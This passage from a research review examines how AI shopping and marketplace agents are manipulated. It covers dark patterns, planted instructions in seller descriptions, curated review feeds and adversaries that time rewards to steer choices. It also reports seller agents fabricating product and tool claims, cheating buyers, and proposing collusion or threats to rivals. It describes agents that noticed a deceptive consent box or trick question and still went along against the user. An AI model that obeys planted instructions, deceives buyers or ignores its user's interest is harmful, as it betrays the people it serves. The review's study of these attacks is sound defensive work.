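Real sites often combine dark patterns, so Ersoy and colleagues also tested two, three and four at a time. As the number of patterns grew, agents finished fewer tasks and were more likely to fall for at least one pattern. Some of the increase in falling for patterns is expected because each added pattern gives an agent another chance to fall for one. If each pattern worked 41% of the time independently of the others, an agent would fall for at least one of two patterns in 65% of runs, and at least one of four in 88%.

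Some patterns that never worked alone began to work in combination, which arithmetic can't explain. BrowserUse ignored an advertisement asking for political donations when it was the only dark pattern on a news site. With three others switched on, the agent opened several pop-ups at once, kept clicking the page behind them and hit the donation button. The code for the pop-ups may have crowded out other information about the page or confused the agent about what was on it. The researchers looked closely at only two such cases, so this explanation is tentative.

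The researchers also redesigned a pop-up that offered a premium subscription, changing its appearance, its underlying code or both. Three agents had always failed this task without being deceived, and still did. The other three finished fewer tasks with the redesigned pop-ups, and were deceived less often or just as often. One change replaced the text on the buttons with pictures of it. An agent that can't read a button may get stuck instead of being deceived, so a shop that wants to sell subscriptions to agents has a reason to make its deceptive pop-ups easy for them to read.

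### Noticing a trick and going along with it

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) tested six agents on 16 tasks, each on a separate website with a different dark pattern. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) connected to a browser. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were products built for operating a computer.

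All six agents resisted false urgency, claims of scarcity or popularity, shaming and emotional appeals. Less obvious tricks worked better. All four general-purpose models left a harmful default in place, gave in to a forced disclosure and paid for an item that the site had slipped into the basket. A confusingly worded question about consent fooled all of them except Gemini. Operator and Claude Computer Use avoided paying for the extra item, and they stopped to ask the user about the default, the disclosure and the consent question.

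People also struggled with the quiet tricks. Working alone, only a third of them changed the harmful default, but 70% dealt with the extra item. (Each figure comes from about a dozen people, and they did better overall when supervising Operator.)

Tang and colleagues read the reasons agents gave for their actions to find out whether they had noticed the tricks. No agent mentioned a manipulation in more than six of the 16 tasks, so much of the success was probably luck. GPT-4o, for example, avoided an emotional sales pitch because it picked the first item with a reasonable price. If the shop had listed the product with the emotional pitch first, GPT-4o might have bought it.

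In other cases, agents noticed the relevant detail but did not act on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a consent box for sharing the user's information was already ticked, and left it ticked. Claude also noticed a duplicate item in the basket and checked out anyway. Tang and colleagues describe this as awareness that fails to lead to protection. That may overstate what the agents understood, since an agent can see a ticked box without realising that the user would want it cleared.

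*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) reports a clearer case, in which an agent recognised a trick question and still answered it wrongly. The question used a double negative to ask about data sharing. The agent called the wording deceptive, worked out that a "yes" would allow the sharing, and said that it did not want to allow this, but then answered yes.

### Why finishing the task can conflict with protecting the user

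Suppose an agent is buying a $30 steel kettle for a shopper who values it at $45, and finds that the basket includes a $9 guarantee she doesn't want. A second shop sells the same kettle for $33.

| What the agent does | Shopper's surplus | Order placed at the first shop? |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the guarantee and pays | $15 | Yes |
| Pays for both | $6 | Yes |
| Leaves and buys from the second shop | $12 | No |
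| Gives up | $0 | No |

If the agent aims only to place the order it was given, the first two outcomes are equally good. It has a reason to prefer paying for both, which takes fewer steps and carries less risk of getting stuck. It also has a reason to avoid the second shop, even though going there would leave the shopper $6 better off than paying for the guarantee. Tang and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in their agents, which skipped corrections that needed extra steps.

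In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026), an agent that pays for an item the shop slipped into the basket still counts as having completed its task, so completion rates alone don't show which agents make this mistake.

Caution can also leave the shopper worse off if the agent gives up whenever something looks wrong. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving agents explicit rules for checking the basket and the total. With only a brief warning, GPT-5.1 completed 53% of the tasks in which the basket contained an unwanted item, and it paid for the item every time it reached the checkout. With the rules, it acted unsafely in only 11% of the runs that reached the checkout, but it completed just 9% of the tasks. GPT-4o's unsafe rate fell from 100% to 14%, while its completion rate rose slightly, from 42% to 46%. Safety and task completion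 can therefore conflict, but an agent can achieve both by removing the unwanted item.

### Are newer agents harder to deceive?

Two tests of similar models found very different rates of susceptibility. DECEPTICON, by Cuvin and colleagues, tested agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 from saved copies of real websites. On the generated tasks, dark patterns worked on agents 60 to 79% of the time and on people 31% of the time. When the researchers removed the patterns, agents completed almost every task, so general incompetence can't explain the result.

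*SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites and found no significant overall difference between agents and people in how often they avoided them. Five agents avoided the patterns 62 to 68% of the time, compared with 67.5% for 29 people. GPT-5 was deceived in 71% of DECEPTICON's generated tasks but only 32% of those in SusBench. Much of that gap must come from the tests and the software around the model.

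The way Cuvin and colleagues made the generated tasks may partly explain why agents did worse than people. They had an agent attempt each task, then used the result to make the dark pattern harder to avoid. This was one round of the kind of search a learned adversary would carry out, and it was aimed at agents, not people. But agents also did worse than people on the tasks from real websites, so this can't be the whole explanation.

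The tests also differ in what they require of the agent. False social proof worked on agents 60 to 94% of the time in DECEPTICON and only 6 to 7% in SusBench. In the SusBench example, the invented popularity claim appears beside a free trial the user never asked for, so the agent only has to decline the trial. In DECEPTICON, such claims can bias the choice between products, where popularity looks like relevant evidence.

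SusBench found, as Tang and colleagues did, that subtle tricks work best. People and agents combined avoided hidden information only 11% of the time, pre-selected options 29% and trick wording 45%. The 11% figure probably overstates the harm, since everyone who didn't click to see an extra fee counted as falling for the trick, including those who would have been willing to pay it.

What an agent can see also affects which tricks work. Agents that saw only screenshots avoided 66% of pop-up advertisements, while those that also read the page's code avoided at least 93%, probably because the code helped them find a faint close button. But the screenshot agents avoided 84% of advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, while the others avoided only 45 to 69%. The other agents' software sometimes drew a box around the button that left out the word "Advertisement" just above it.

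The 2026 test by Shi and colleagues includes newer models. These are the rates of unsafe behaviour among runs that reached the trick, when the agents had only a brief warning that websites might not be trustworthy:

| Trick | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up offer | 53% | 0% | 62% |
| Pop-up tailored to the shopper's goal | 83% | 2% | 100% |
| Unwanted item in the basket | 100% | 100% | 100% |
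| Total 20% too high | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.1 almost never clicked pop-ups, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still clicked them, and neither was better than GPT-4o at catching overcharges at checkout. Even when the rules required GPT-5.1 to check the total, it accepted the 20% overcharge every time. It did better when the total was 50% or 100% too high, so a shop could profit by keeping its overcharges small.

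Low deception rates need checking against task completion rates. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) found that three small models were deceived in 2 to 23.5% of tasks, and the model deceived most often was also the only one to complete more than 10% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so these results may not hold for the agents people use now.

### Choosing what the agent reads before it decides

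A page without deceptive buttons can also mislead an agent through the evidence it presents. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) isolates this effect by pairing an accurate chart with a misleading one and keeping the available actions the same. The misleading evidence can also be outside the shop's own site. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) describes a seller who truthfully says that a product is free of some made-up substance. The agent searches for the substance, finds planted websites that warn of its dangers, and gives a lower rating to every rival product that doesn't make the same statement. Some leading models were vulnerable to this.

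Someone who controls which documents an agent reads can mislead it without inventing anything. If 1,000 people have reviewed a steel kettle and 10% were unhappy, the shop has 100 bad reviews to choose from. If it shows the agent only 50 of those, the kettle will look terrible, even though every review is genuine.

*Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (Usman, 2026) tested this kind of selection in 2,785 runs with four small open models. The agent scrolled through ten batches of five social-media posts, reacting to each post, and then chose between three options. In the main task, it advised a chief executive on whether staff should return to the office, split their time or work remotely. Usman changed only the posts, keeping the model, instructions and final question the same.

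After reading a random mix of posts, Llama 3.2 recommended remote work in all 20 runs. After 50 posts in favour of the office, it recommended remote work in 10 runs and chose the compromise option in most of the others. Gemma 4's recommendations for remote work fell from 8 in 20 runs to none. Two Qwen models almost always chose the compromise, whatever they had read. One-sided posts also raised Llama's support for a universal basic income from 5% to 100%.

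The paper also says that a one-sided feed cannot change a decision the model already favours. This is hard to reconcile with Llama's results, since Llama had favoured remote work every time. The one-sided posts were written to persuade, while the ordinary ones varied in strength, so the change in advice could reflect better arguments as well as biased selection.

In October 2026, Usman revised and retitled the paper, dropped the claim about existing preferences, and matched the posts for length, strength of opinion and rhetorical intensity. Selecting which posts to show still steered one agent, but changing only their order had no detectable effect. In seven further open models, the average effect over six decisions ranged from about a tenth to about four-fifths of a step between neighbouring options. Three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent showed no statistically significant effect from 45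 one-sided documents, but did respond measurably to sets of five. Usman points out that the lack of a significant effect does not prove that they are robust.

An agent is right to let reviews change its view of a product, and it would be a poor shopper if it ignored 50 bad ones. Its mistake is to treat the reviews as a fair sample when the shop has picked them. The result for order is somewhat reassuring about platforms that can only rearrange what an agent reads in full.

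## How do agents fare in markets where sellers compete to influence them?

In most of the tests so far, researchers wrote the shops' pages and left them unchanged. In a market, sellers can answer an agent's questions, make it offers, and rewrite their descriptions when a rival wins more orders.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market with agents on both sides. A customer's agent searches a directory of restaurants or building contractors, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The customer's utility, or surplus, from an order is

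*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*.

*V* is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F*, the fit, is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *P* is the price.

One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Suppose the plate costs $11 on average, so that *V* is $22, and three restaurants make offers:

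| Restaurant | Outdoor seating and live music? | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | $9 | 22 × 1 − 9 = $13 |
| B | Both | $13 | 22 × 1 − 13 = $9 |
| C | No live music | $8 | 22 × 0 − 8 = −$8 |

C has the lowest price, but ordering there is a dominated choice because the customer would be better off ordering nothing. To avoid ordering there, the agent has to find out about the music before it pays.

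When given the three best matches for each request, the better models came close to the highest possible consumer welfare, the sum of all customers' utilities. The agents did less well when they had to write their own search queries, but the commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items.

### False claims and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues then put manipulative text in a business's description and counted the payments it received.

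| Tactic | What the description contains | Models it worked on |
|---|---|---|
| False credentials | Awards and certificates the business does not hold | GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-4B |
| Invented popularity | Made-up reviews and customer numbers | GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-4B |
| Fear about rivals | Warnings of contamination at nearby restaurants | No model singled out |
| Planted instructions | Text posing as an order to choose this business, in some cases with invented emergencies at its rivals | GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-4B; Gemini 2.5 Flash in part |

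Planted instructions were by far the most effective manipulation, and diverted every payment by GPT-4o and the two small open models to the manipulating business. Gemini 2.5 Flash was swayed only by the planted instructions that invented emergencies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulation. The paper also counts GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, although a caption on Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* web page calls it significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

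Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance contrasts with the behaviour of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which followed persuasive labels more than any other model in the single-shop tests. The difference may be partly due to the task. Here the agent had a list of requirements and was told to find the lowest price, so labels had less room to influence its choice. Most of these agents also paid whichever seller replied first, which would make them look resistant to flattering descriptions even if they weren't.

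### The advantage of replying first

When three businesses sent offers, the models chose the first to arrive 60 to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The order in which the search listed the businesses hardly mattered to the stronger models, so they were responding to the time of arrival. (Qwen3-4B was an exception, and picked the business listed third in more than half of its choices.)

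Bansal and colleagues estimate that being first gives an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage. That figure is uncertain because most of the published percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably rests on about 15 purchases. That is enough to reveal a bias this large but not to measure it precisely. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of only 4.5.

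If the offers were equally good, as the restaurants were in the test of list order, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first one. But when the agent paid, it didn't have enough information to tell that they were equal. An agent can read the next offer and still accept the first, unless the first is about to expire, so waiting has little downside.

Suppose restaurant A charges $9, restaurant B charges $13, and each is equally likely to reply first. An agent that takes the first offer pays $11 on average, while one that waits for both pays $9. If B then buys faster software and always replies first, the agent that takes the first offer always pays $13, and its customer's average utility falls from $11 to $9. B gains these sales without lying or planting instructions, and it learns that replying faster is worth more than improving its menu or lowering its price.

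Newer work suggests this haste persists. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, requires a model to pass a check for order effects before its preferences are measured. Buecheler and colleagues found a strong preference for products listed first, a related bias that does not involve waiting. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an agent selling a product committed to a buyer who opened at $10.50, slightly above the others. That buyer could pay only $25.40, and the agent never approached the buyer with the largest budget, who could have paid $40.11. After training, the agent sounded out all the buyers before choosing one.

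An early offer can influence a market even when nobody accepts it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that the first offer pulled the other side's opening offers towards it, although those traders were free to start wherever they liked.

### More search results, worse purchases

A customer might expect an agent to do better with more businesses to choose from, since it can read a hundred listings without getting tired. In *Magentic Marketplace*, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered consumer welfare for every model tested. These are Microsoft's approximate figures, on a scale where the best possible total is about 2,200:

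| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5 to 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5 to 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | Over 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | About 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10 to 15 |

Bansal and colleagues put the losses at 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. (Microsoft's text gives GPT-5 a final score of 1,400, but its chart and the 44% loss both point to about 1,100.)

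The researchers suggest that the longer list of results and the bias towards early offers make each other worse. An agent with more results contacts more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may arrive before the good ones. If an agent messages four restaurants, two of which are suitable, and takes the first offer it receives, it has a 50% chance of a suitable meal. If it messages 100 restaurants and only three are suitable, the chance is 3%.

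Haste can explain only part of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the most messages but lost only about a fifth of its welfare, so it must have rejected most of the unsuitable offers. Claude Sonnet 4 lost the most while sending few messages. According to Microsoft, it often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted, a failure that occurs before any offer arrives. Making agents wait for every offer before choosing would show how much of the loss is due to haste.

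A fast but mediocre seller benefits from the longer list in either case, because it would be left out of a search that returns three results but has a chance to reply first when the search returns 100.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the GPT-5 result needs especially cautious reading because Bansal and colleagues ran the model with minimal reasoning. Wadi and Ma found that more reasoning effort reduced the effect of a product's position, and it might help here too. Also, nobody in the simulated market could learn from experience. A customer who had paid for a meal without music could not avoid that restaurant next time or warn others, as people can with reviews and ratings.

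### Do ratings keep seller agents honest?

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, 2026) gave agents a rating system and let the sellers decide whether to cheat. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers could make high- or low-quality goods and advertise either as high quality. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, but learnt the true quality only after paying.

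| What the seller does | Seller's profit per item | Buyer's surplus per item |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high quality | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | $6 | −$4 |

A seller could spend $18 on production in each round. It could make four high-quality items and earn a $16 profit by selling them honestly, or make nine low-quality items and earn $54 if buyers paid the high-quality price for all of them.

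Some sellers cheated without being told to. In one set of five runs, they passed off low-quality goods as high-quality ones in an average of 46 out of 357 sales, or about 13%. In another set, such goods made up 26% of items listed. About 11 times per run, sellers also used an option to wipe their ratings and start afresh. When the researchers asked them to imagine that the market was about to close, every seller said it would switch to low quality.

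Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents exploit weaknesses in reputation systems. The answers about closing the market are weak evidence for this, because the agents were choosing between two prepared options in an imagined situation. A larger problem is that buyers had so much money that every item sold, whatever the seller's ratings, so a bad reputation did not hurt a seller's sales. Cheating was always the most profitable strategy, yet these sellers were honest most of the time. The experiment shows that GPT-4o will sometimes cheat when ratings have no consequences, but not that it can exploit a system where ratings affect sales.

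Buying products advertised as high quality was reasonable on average. About 18% of those claims were false, so a purchase still brought an expected surplus of about $2.60. The buyers' mistake was to keep buying from the sellers with the worst records, which gave those sellers no reason to change.

The researchers also tested a warrant, an $8 deposit that a seller may attach to a claim of high quality. A buyer who receives poor goods can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, a seller who cheats expects to earn 6 − 8*p* dollars, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once *p* exceeds a quarter. With warrants available, false sales fell to 3% and the buyers' total surplus nearly doubled, from $776 to $1,485 per run.

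Ratings can discourage false claims without a deposit if they affect sales. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents writing product listings under competitive pressure made up attributes in 63 to 80% of listings, despite being told to be honest. The platform then lowered a seller's rating when complaints rose above the number that honest sellers receive by mistake, and a lower rating meant fewer sales. False claims fell sharply when sellers whose rating had dropped were also sent a short note prompting them to reconsider what they were doing. Sellers whose ratings could not fall kept making up attributes.

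### When every seller inflates its description

A market may have no rating system, or one too new to help. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied sellers in such markets, using newer models and real software tools that collect data, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. A buyer agent received a question, such as what an Amazon product's bestseller rank was, and chose one tool after reading only the ten descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool on every product and account, so they knew which tools could answer each of the 360 questions per platform. On Amazon, the best tool answered 92% of the questions and four tools answered none.

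Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The seller saw a real sample of its tool's output, all the current descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each tool. It was instructed to get its tool chosen more often, with no mention of rivals or honesty. There were 20 markets, one for each combination of five seller models, two buyer agents (Claude Code and Codex) and two platforms.

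Under all five models, the tool descriptions eventually claimed more than the human-written originals, including data that the tools mostly failed to return. The exaggeration was mild with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Across these four models' 16 markets, buyers' success never fell by more than seven points. It rose in 11 of them, probably because longer feature lists helped buyers identify the capable tools.

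With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, the market broke down. About half of what a description claimed was missing from the sample its seller had seen. Sellers also copied the wording of the winning tools until the descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then chose the first tool on the list 61 to 79% of the time. Because the researchers shuffled the list for every question, this was close to choosing at random, and success fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

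One Amazon tool shows why honest descriptions did not last. The tool was a database of sellers' contact details and could not answer any of the questions. It won no customers while its description was accurate. When its Gemini agent began to present it as a source of product data, buyers chose it up to 53 times a round. The agent twice went back to describing it as a contact database, and both times buyers stopped choosing it until the agent copied its rivals again.

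Adding one sentence to the sellers' instructions greatly changed how often buyers succeeded. In shorter reruns with Gemini sellers, buyers succeeded 41% of the time under the original instructions, 94% when sellers were also told to claim only what their tools return, and 30% when sellers were told instead that their revenue depended entirely on being chosen. The honesty sentence worked much better here than the honesty instruction did for Yang and colleagues, so platforms cannot rely on it. Sellers who profit from inflated claims also have little reason to include it.

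Training can push models the same way. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win sales in a simulation and found that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

The collapse in *Toolflation* is probably worse than it would be in a real store. Buyers had no reviews, brand names or usage figures, could not switch to another tool after a failure, and began each question with no memory of the last. All ten sellers in a market also ran on the same model, so the experiment does not show whether a few honest sellers would have stayed honest or copied the others.

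Some evidence suggests that agents may copy their competitors' bad conduct. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between rival agents running simulated vending machines. About one in eight contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. Agents that received such an email had 65% higher odds of replying in kind. This is consistent with bad conduct spreading through a market, but it is only a correlation, and the emails went to competitors rather than customers.

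A buyer can check one dishonest seller's claims against those of honest rivals. But competition can push those rivals to exaggerate just as much, and it can reward quick replies so heavily that the agent never compares sellers. Ratings could restore some of the lost information, but only if agents read them before buying and reject sellers with bad ones.

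## Can an adversary steer an agent by deciding when to reward it?

Suppose an office agent buys coffee every week from one of two sellers on a marketplace. The marketplace has promised to attach 25 vouchers to each seller over 100 weeks, and the agent learns only at checkout whether the seller it picked has one that week. The marketplace earns more commission on the first seller. To steer the agent toward that seller, it can release the first seller's vouchers in weeks when the agent is likely to choose that seller, and the second seller's in weeks when the agent is likely not to choose the second. Unlike false market news, this involves no lie, because each seller gets the 25 vouchers promised. But the agent would find more of the first seller's vouchers and come to see that seller as more generous.

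Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, set people almost the same problem. They define choice engineering as using quantitative models to shape choices, whereas choice architecture relies on qualitative principles from psychology. Their task has 100 trials and two options. In each trial, the designer may place a reward on one option, both or neither, but each option must receive exactly 25 rewards over the session. The player then picks an option and sees only whether it carried a reward.

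One psychological principle is that first impressions last. A designer who relies on it would put all 25 of the target's rewards at the start and all 25 of the other option's at the end. Dan and Loewenstein tried this on a simulated player that used Q-learning, a standard model of learning from rewards. Such a player keeps an estimate *V* of what each option is worth and, after each choice, corrects the estimate for the option it chose:

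new *V* = *V* + *A*(*r* − *V*).

Here *r* is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and the learning rate *A* sets the size of the correction. If *A* is 0.2, a first reward raises the estimate from 0 to 0.2, and a trial without a reward then lowers it to 0.16. The estimate for the option the player didn't choose stays the same, so the player learns nothing from rewards it missed.

The first-impressions schedule led this player to choose the target 55% of the time. A schedule optimised for Q-learning raised that to 64%, and a neural network that placed each reward based on the player's earlier choices reached 70%. The gains depended on having the right model of the player. Schedules optimised for CATIE, a different model of choice, reached only 53% and 52%.

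Dan and Loewenstein then invited other researchers to compete at steering real people. Technion UK (2025) reports that the most effective schedule was built on CATIE. However, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their own adaptive algorithm beat every other entry, with people choosing the target 69.8% of the time. Both claims can be true if Technion UK means only schedules fixed in advance.

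The adaptive algorithm used no mathematical model of choice. It rewarded the target option in an easy-to-follow pattern, at first on every second choice and later on every third, fourth and fifth. The pattern stopped whenever a person tried the other option.

### Practising on a copy

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) replaced the hand-written theory of learning with a neural network. They trained it on the choices of 484 people until it could predict what a person would choose next. They trained a second network, the adversary, which placed the rewards and scored a point whenever the first network chose the target.

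Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary against a copy because training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with people. When they then tested the adversary on 157 new people, the participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the copy.

Each adversary learnt a strategy specific to the kind of player it was trained to steer. The adversary trained to steer people got a Q-learning player to choose the target only 55% of the time, and the one trained to steer Q-learning got the model of human choice to do so 58% of the time.

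In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol but not when they saw a rare one. The adversary couldn't see their responses, so it relied on its training to decide when the rare symbols appeared. This raised the average number of mistakes in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7. A seller with a good enough copy of an agent might similarly plan its offers without watching the agent itself.

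In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four language models. The model plays a space explorer who visits Planet X or Planet Y to find gold coins, and each prompt lists all its earlier visits and what it found. The researchers first recorded 100 sessions with GPT-4 and 200 with each of the others, in which each planet gave coins at random with a probability of 25%. For each model, they trained a network on these choices to predict the next one, then trained an adversary against that network. Finally, they ran the adversary against the language model itself, using the network's predictions from the model's real choices to place the next reward.

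The first step is much easier with a language model than with people. A seller doesn't need records of a particular shopper's agent if it can pay for access to the same underlying model. Running 200 sessions of 100 trials each gives it 20,000 choices to learn from. This adversary sends the agent no messages, unlike the bargaining opponents that Wang, Politi and colleagues found by searching over prompts.

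### Hiding a reward in plain sight

The rewards are in place before the agent chooses, so the adversary has to predict where it will go. Here is an invented session of eight trials with two rewards for each option:

| Trial | Reward on target? | Reward on other option? | Agent picks | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Target | Reward |
| 2 | No | Yes | Target | Nothing |
| 3 | No | No | Target | Nothing |
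| 4 | No | No | Other | Nothing |
| 5 | Yes | No | Target | Reward |
| 6 | No | Yes | Target | Nothing |
| 7 | No | No | Target | Nothing |
| 8 | No | No | Target | Nothing |

An early reward draws the agent to the target. On trial 2 the adversary predicts that the agent will stay, so it puts a reward on the other option, where the agent won't find it. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" a reward. After two trials without a reward, the agent is more likely to switch, so the adversary leaves the other option empty on trial 4. It then puts another reward on the target to keep the agent there. By the end, the agent has found rewards on two of its seven visits to the target and none on its single visit to the other option, although both options had the same number of rewards.

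Zhang and colleagues' adversaries worked in much this way. They usually gave the target a run of rewards at the start, then paid it only now and then, mostly when the model's loyalty seemed to be fading. These are the shares of choices that went to the target:

| Player | Random rewards | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |
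| People (Dezfouli and colleagues) | About 50% | 70% |

The models differed in a way that the first column doesn't show. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 consistently preferred Planet Y, and the adversary had to overcome that preference. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 chose X almost all the time in some sessions and Y almost all the time in others, so the adversary mainly had to make sure they settled on X.

Steering an agent through the timing of rewards may not require a trained adversary. If a model stays with whichever option first gives it coins, a designer could get much the same result by placing the target option's rewards at the start. Zhang and colleagues compared their trained adversaries with random rewards, so the experiment does not show how much training adds over this simpler method.

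Three of the models were much easier to steer than people. This may be partly because each model's predictor had to imitate only that model in every session, while the human predictor had to fit 484 people with different habits.

GPT-3.5 was the exception because it kept checking the other planet, especially once the rewards on the target had run out.

### Control is not the same as loss

An agent that picks the target in all 100 trials collects exactly 25 of the 50 rewards. An agent that picks at random also collects 25 on average, because it has an even chance of getting each reward. Raising GPT-4's target choices from 57% to 93% therefore shows that an adversary can steer its choices, but not that it earns fewer rewards as a result.

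An agent can miss rewards, though. In the eight-trial session, choosing the other option on trials 2 and 6 and the target on trials 1 and 5 would have earned four rewards instead of two. The people in Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' experiment earned no more than chance on average. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest. Some of that gap comes from the rules, which forced the algorithm to release its leftover rewards for the other option near the end, when people who were still exploring could find them. At one cent a reward, people who stuck with the target earned about three cents less.

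The experiments described so far all gave the options equal budgets, so they can't show whether timing could outweigh a real difference between the options. Researchers could test this, and whether the manipulation harms the principal, by making the budgets unequal. If the target had 15 rewards and the other option 35, an agent that always chose the target would earn 20 fewer than one that always chose the other. An adversary that still attracted 93% of choices to the target would then be leading the agent into a worse policy. But it would also have 35 rewards to hide instead of 25, and a single misplaced one might alert the agent to the better option.

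Falsifying the rewards would be a stronger attack. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), attackers corrupt the rewards given to a small transformer, which is much simpler than a language model and chooses among five options. The marketplace's agent could detect similar corruption by checking its receipts, but that check would not reveal a timing attack, because every voucher the agent received was real and it has no record of the ones it missed.

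### Do newer models still lock in?

The models that Zhang and colleagues tested are now outdated. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave the two-planet task without an adversary to somewhat newer models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a version of DeepSeek). When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models almost always visited planet X first and tended to stay there if it rewarded them early.

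At temperature 0, the models made at least four-fifths of their choices on one planet in 90% to 97% of sessions. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time. Rarely switching did not reduce their total winnings, which stayed close to 25, the average for any strategy when both planets give rewards at random.

Wang, Ward and Zhang explain it with a learning model that updates its values by the formula given earlier. The chance of choosing X also depends on a number τ, which measures how consistently the player picks whichever option looks better:

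P(X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(*V*ₓ − *V*ᵧ))).

The estimated learning rates are low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and the estimated values of τ are very close to 5, the highest the analysis allowed. By these estimates, the models revise their opinions slowly and act on small differences between those opinions.

However, the formula predicts less rigidity than the player shows. If X has given a reward a quarter of the time, so that *V*ₓ is about 0.25, and Y has never given one, a player with τ = 5 should still choose Y in about 22% of trials. Leaving X only 3% of the time would require a τ of about 14. Wang, Ward and Zhang argue that the estimates near 5 reflect real behaviour and not a limit on τ, but they also say that a version with a tendency to repeat the last choice might fit better. If that tendency is the real cause, an adversary would need rewards mainly to win the first few choices, since the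 player would then tend to repeat them.

When planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and planet Y 25%, the models collected 73 to 74 rewards in their best settings. This is weak evidence that they learned from the rewards, because the better planet was always the one they tended to visit first, and a player that chose X every time would average 75. Making Y the better planet would test whether the models can learn to abandon a bad first choice, which an agent must also do to escape an adversary.

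Persistence appears in newer models too. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a game in which players fill nets and may switch goals when a better offer appears. People tend to stay with a goal long after it has stopped being the best one. GPT-5 persisted even more than people and filled fewer nets on average, although it chose just as well when it switched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also filled fewer nets than people and was worse at picking the best alternative. The offers appeared in random order, so a preference for the first one listed can't explain the result. No adversary manipulated the offers, but one could exploit this habit by making a good offer first and letting it get worse.

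### An investment game against a trained partner

The agent can protect itself more easily in the multi-round trust game, which Dezfouli and colleagues used with people and Zhang and colleagues with language models. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and may send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum and keeps the rest.

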